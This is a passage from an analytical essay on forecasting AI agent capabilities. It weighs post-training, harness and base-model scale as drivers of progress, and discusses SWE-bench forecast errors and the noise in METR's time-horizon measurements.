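| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
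| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1 times |

Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that four times the effective compute is worth half a year of progress, so a gain of 5 is worth seven months and a gain of 20 is worth 13. But these are one-off gains, and most apply to a narrow set of tasks, while extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900, for example, would be absurd as a measure of general progress. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other researchers' experiments and had low confidence in the individual estimates.

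"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" predicted that researchers would keep finding cheap improvements and combining them, and they largely have. Models now routinely write out their reasoning, use tools and work inside harnesses. The paper's finding that the additional training usually cost less than 1% of the original run is badly out of date for frontier agents. Cursor, for example, increased reinforcement learning more than 20-fold between two versions of Composer.

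Two open questions matter most for a forecast: how much improvements to post-training and harnesses add up to when combined, and how their gains change as models grow. Researchers have observed that many of these improvements work only on sufficiently large models, which suggests that freezing the base model would also limit later progress in both areas.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made predictions that are easier to check. They first compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict benchmark results. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when pretraining compute replaced the release date. The release date may have worked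 better because it reflects everything that improves over time, including training methods, which pretraining compute doesn't measure. Without the ability score, compute predicted benchmark results slightly better than the release date did.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for agents in a simple harness and for agents in the best available harnesses. The simple harness had two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted 54% in a simple harness and 87% in a specialised one.

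The first prediction, for simple harnesses, was far too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. The second, for specialised harnesses, was probably too high. A comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread started by tdo (2025), reported a best score of 75% in August, and the highest score that Guo and colleagues list for Opus 4.5 is 77.6%. The forecast gap between simple and specialised harnesses was 33 points, but the gap for Opus 4.5 was less than one point.

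Pimpale and colleagues warned that a new way of training could make their forecasts too cautious, and that they had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the reasoning era. Labs have since trained models on coding tasks like these, so the models probably learned to do much of what specialised harnesses had done for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Flaws in the benchmark may also have lowered the top scores, since OpenAI found substantive problems in many of the tasks it checked. Either way, forecasters shouldn't assume that a gap between harnesses in one generation of models will persist in the next.

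### When tasks become too long to measure

Time horizons are becoming less useful for checking any of these forecasts. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the set of tasks it used until late 2026, because the set had too few long tasks and METR relied on estimates of how long a person would take for some of them.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At METR's latest estimated rate of progress, an agent would take 13 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top. A 1.5-fold gain from a better harness, equal to about two months of progress, would be impossible to see in a single measurement this noisy.

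With so few long tasks, horizon estimates are also more sensitive to small changes. METR (2026) found that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so solving one or two more can raise a model's horizon considerably.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the forecast date of any milestone by about four months. The growth rate could still be biased if METR recruited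 more skilled people for the harder tasks.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so it can measure longer horizons, but it doesn't settle what a very long horizon means. Most months-long work involves other people, while METR's tasks had been self-contained. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or with no help at all, and concludes that it can't tell from its tasks.

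Long-range forecasts also depend on the shape of the time-horizon curve. An AI that could do any task a person can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. METR notes that a prominent forecasting model from the AI Futures Project is highly sensitive to how quickly this happens, and there is little data for estimating it.

### Where the views predict different results

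If environment training drives progress, agents should improve first in occupations where a program can check the result and vendors can build many tasks. Programming, mathematics and security would come early, followed by office work with a clear end state, such as processing refunds. Strategy and research direction would come much later. If base-model scale matters most, progress should be more even across occupations, and a new base model should help even with jobs that nobody has simulated. If pipeline design matters most, productivity in an occupation should rise when companies connect agents to their records and turn their procedures into tools and checks, so two firms in the same industry could see very different gains from the same model.

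Recent results best fit the view that training in real environments drives productivity gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But both tasks require judgement, which could be harder for models to acquire by any method. A stronger test would check whether a larger base model improves judgement without new training aimed at it.

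METR's earlier work gives some support to broad progress, because it found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with horizons of very different lengths. If the trends are parallel, an occupation with a horizon one-tenth as long as software's is only about a year behind at the latest growth rate.

The views also differ on how quickly *open-weight developers*, who publish their models' weights, can catch up. If harnesses drive progress, they could catch up fastest, since many harnesses are public and work with several companies' models. If training environments matter most, they could catch up quickly on skills for which they can buy or generate tasks, but would stay behind on others. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers such as DeepSeek or the maker of Kimi could rise on METR's chart by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. If scale matters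 most, the gap should be similar across skills and shrink mainly when open-weight developers can afford larger training runs.

Cursor's Composer 2.5, which is built on an open base model, fits the second pattern because it did worse relative to frontier models when Cursor added different kinds of problems to its benchmark. An open-weight model that nearly matched frontier models on new, private tasks in many fields, without a larger base, would be better evidence that environment training can replace scale.

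The three views disagree most clearly about models that no longer change. If the pipeline view is right, a model released today should keep becoming more useful for years as engineers improve the software around it. On the other two views, most of the gain requires new weights. Evaluators could test this by running a year-old model in the best current harness. If its horizon rose 1.5-fold while the frontier's rose tenfold, the harness would account for 18% of the year's doublings. To test environment training similarly, a lab would have to apply its newest post-training to last year's base model, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models.

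Forecasters on all sides should also watch how often agents finish real work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares agents' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, on such work with those extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because it converts index scores into time horizons and because some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible.

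If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would follow the benchmark curve with a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will overstate progress on real work by more each year.
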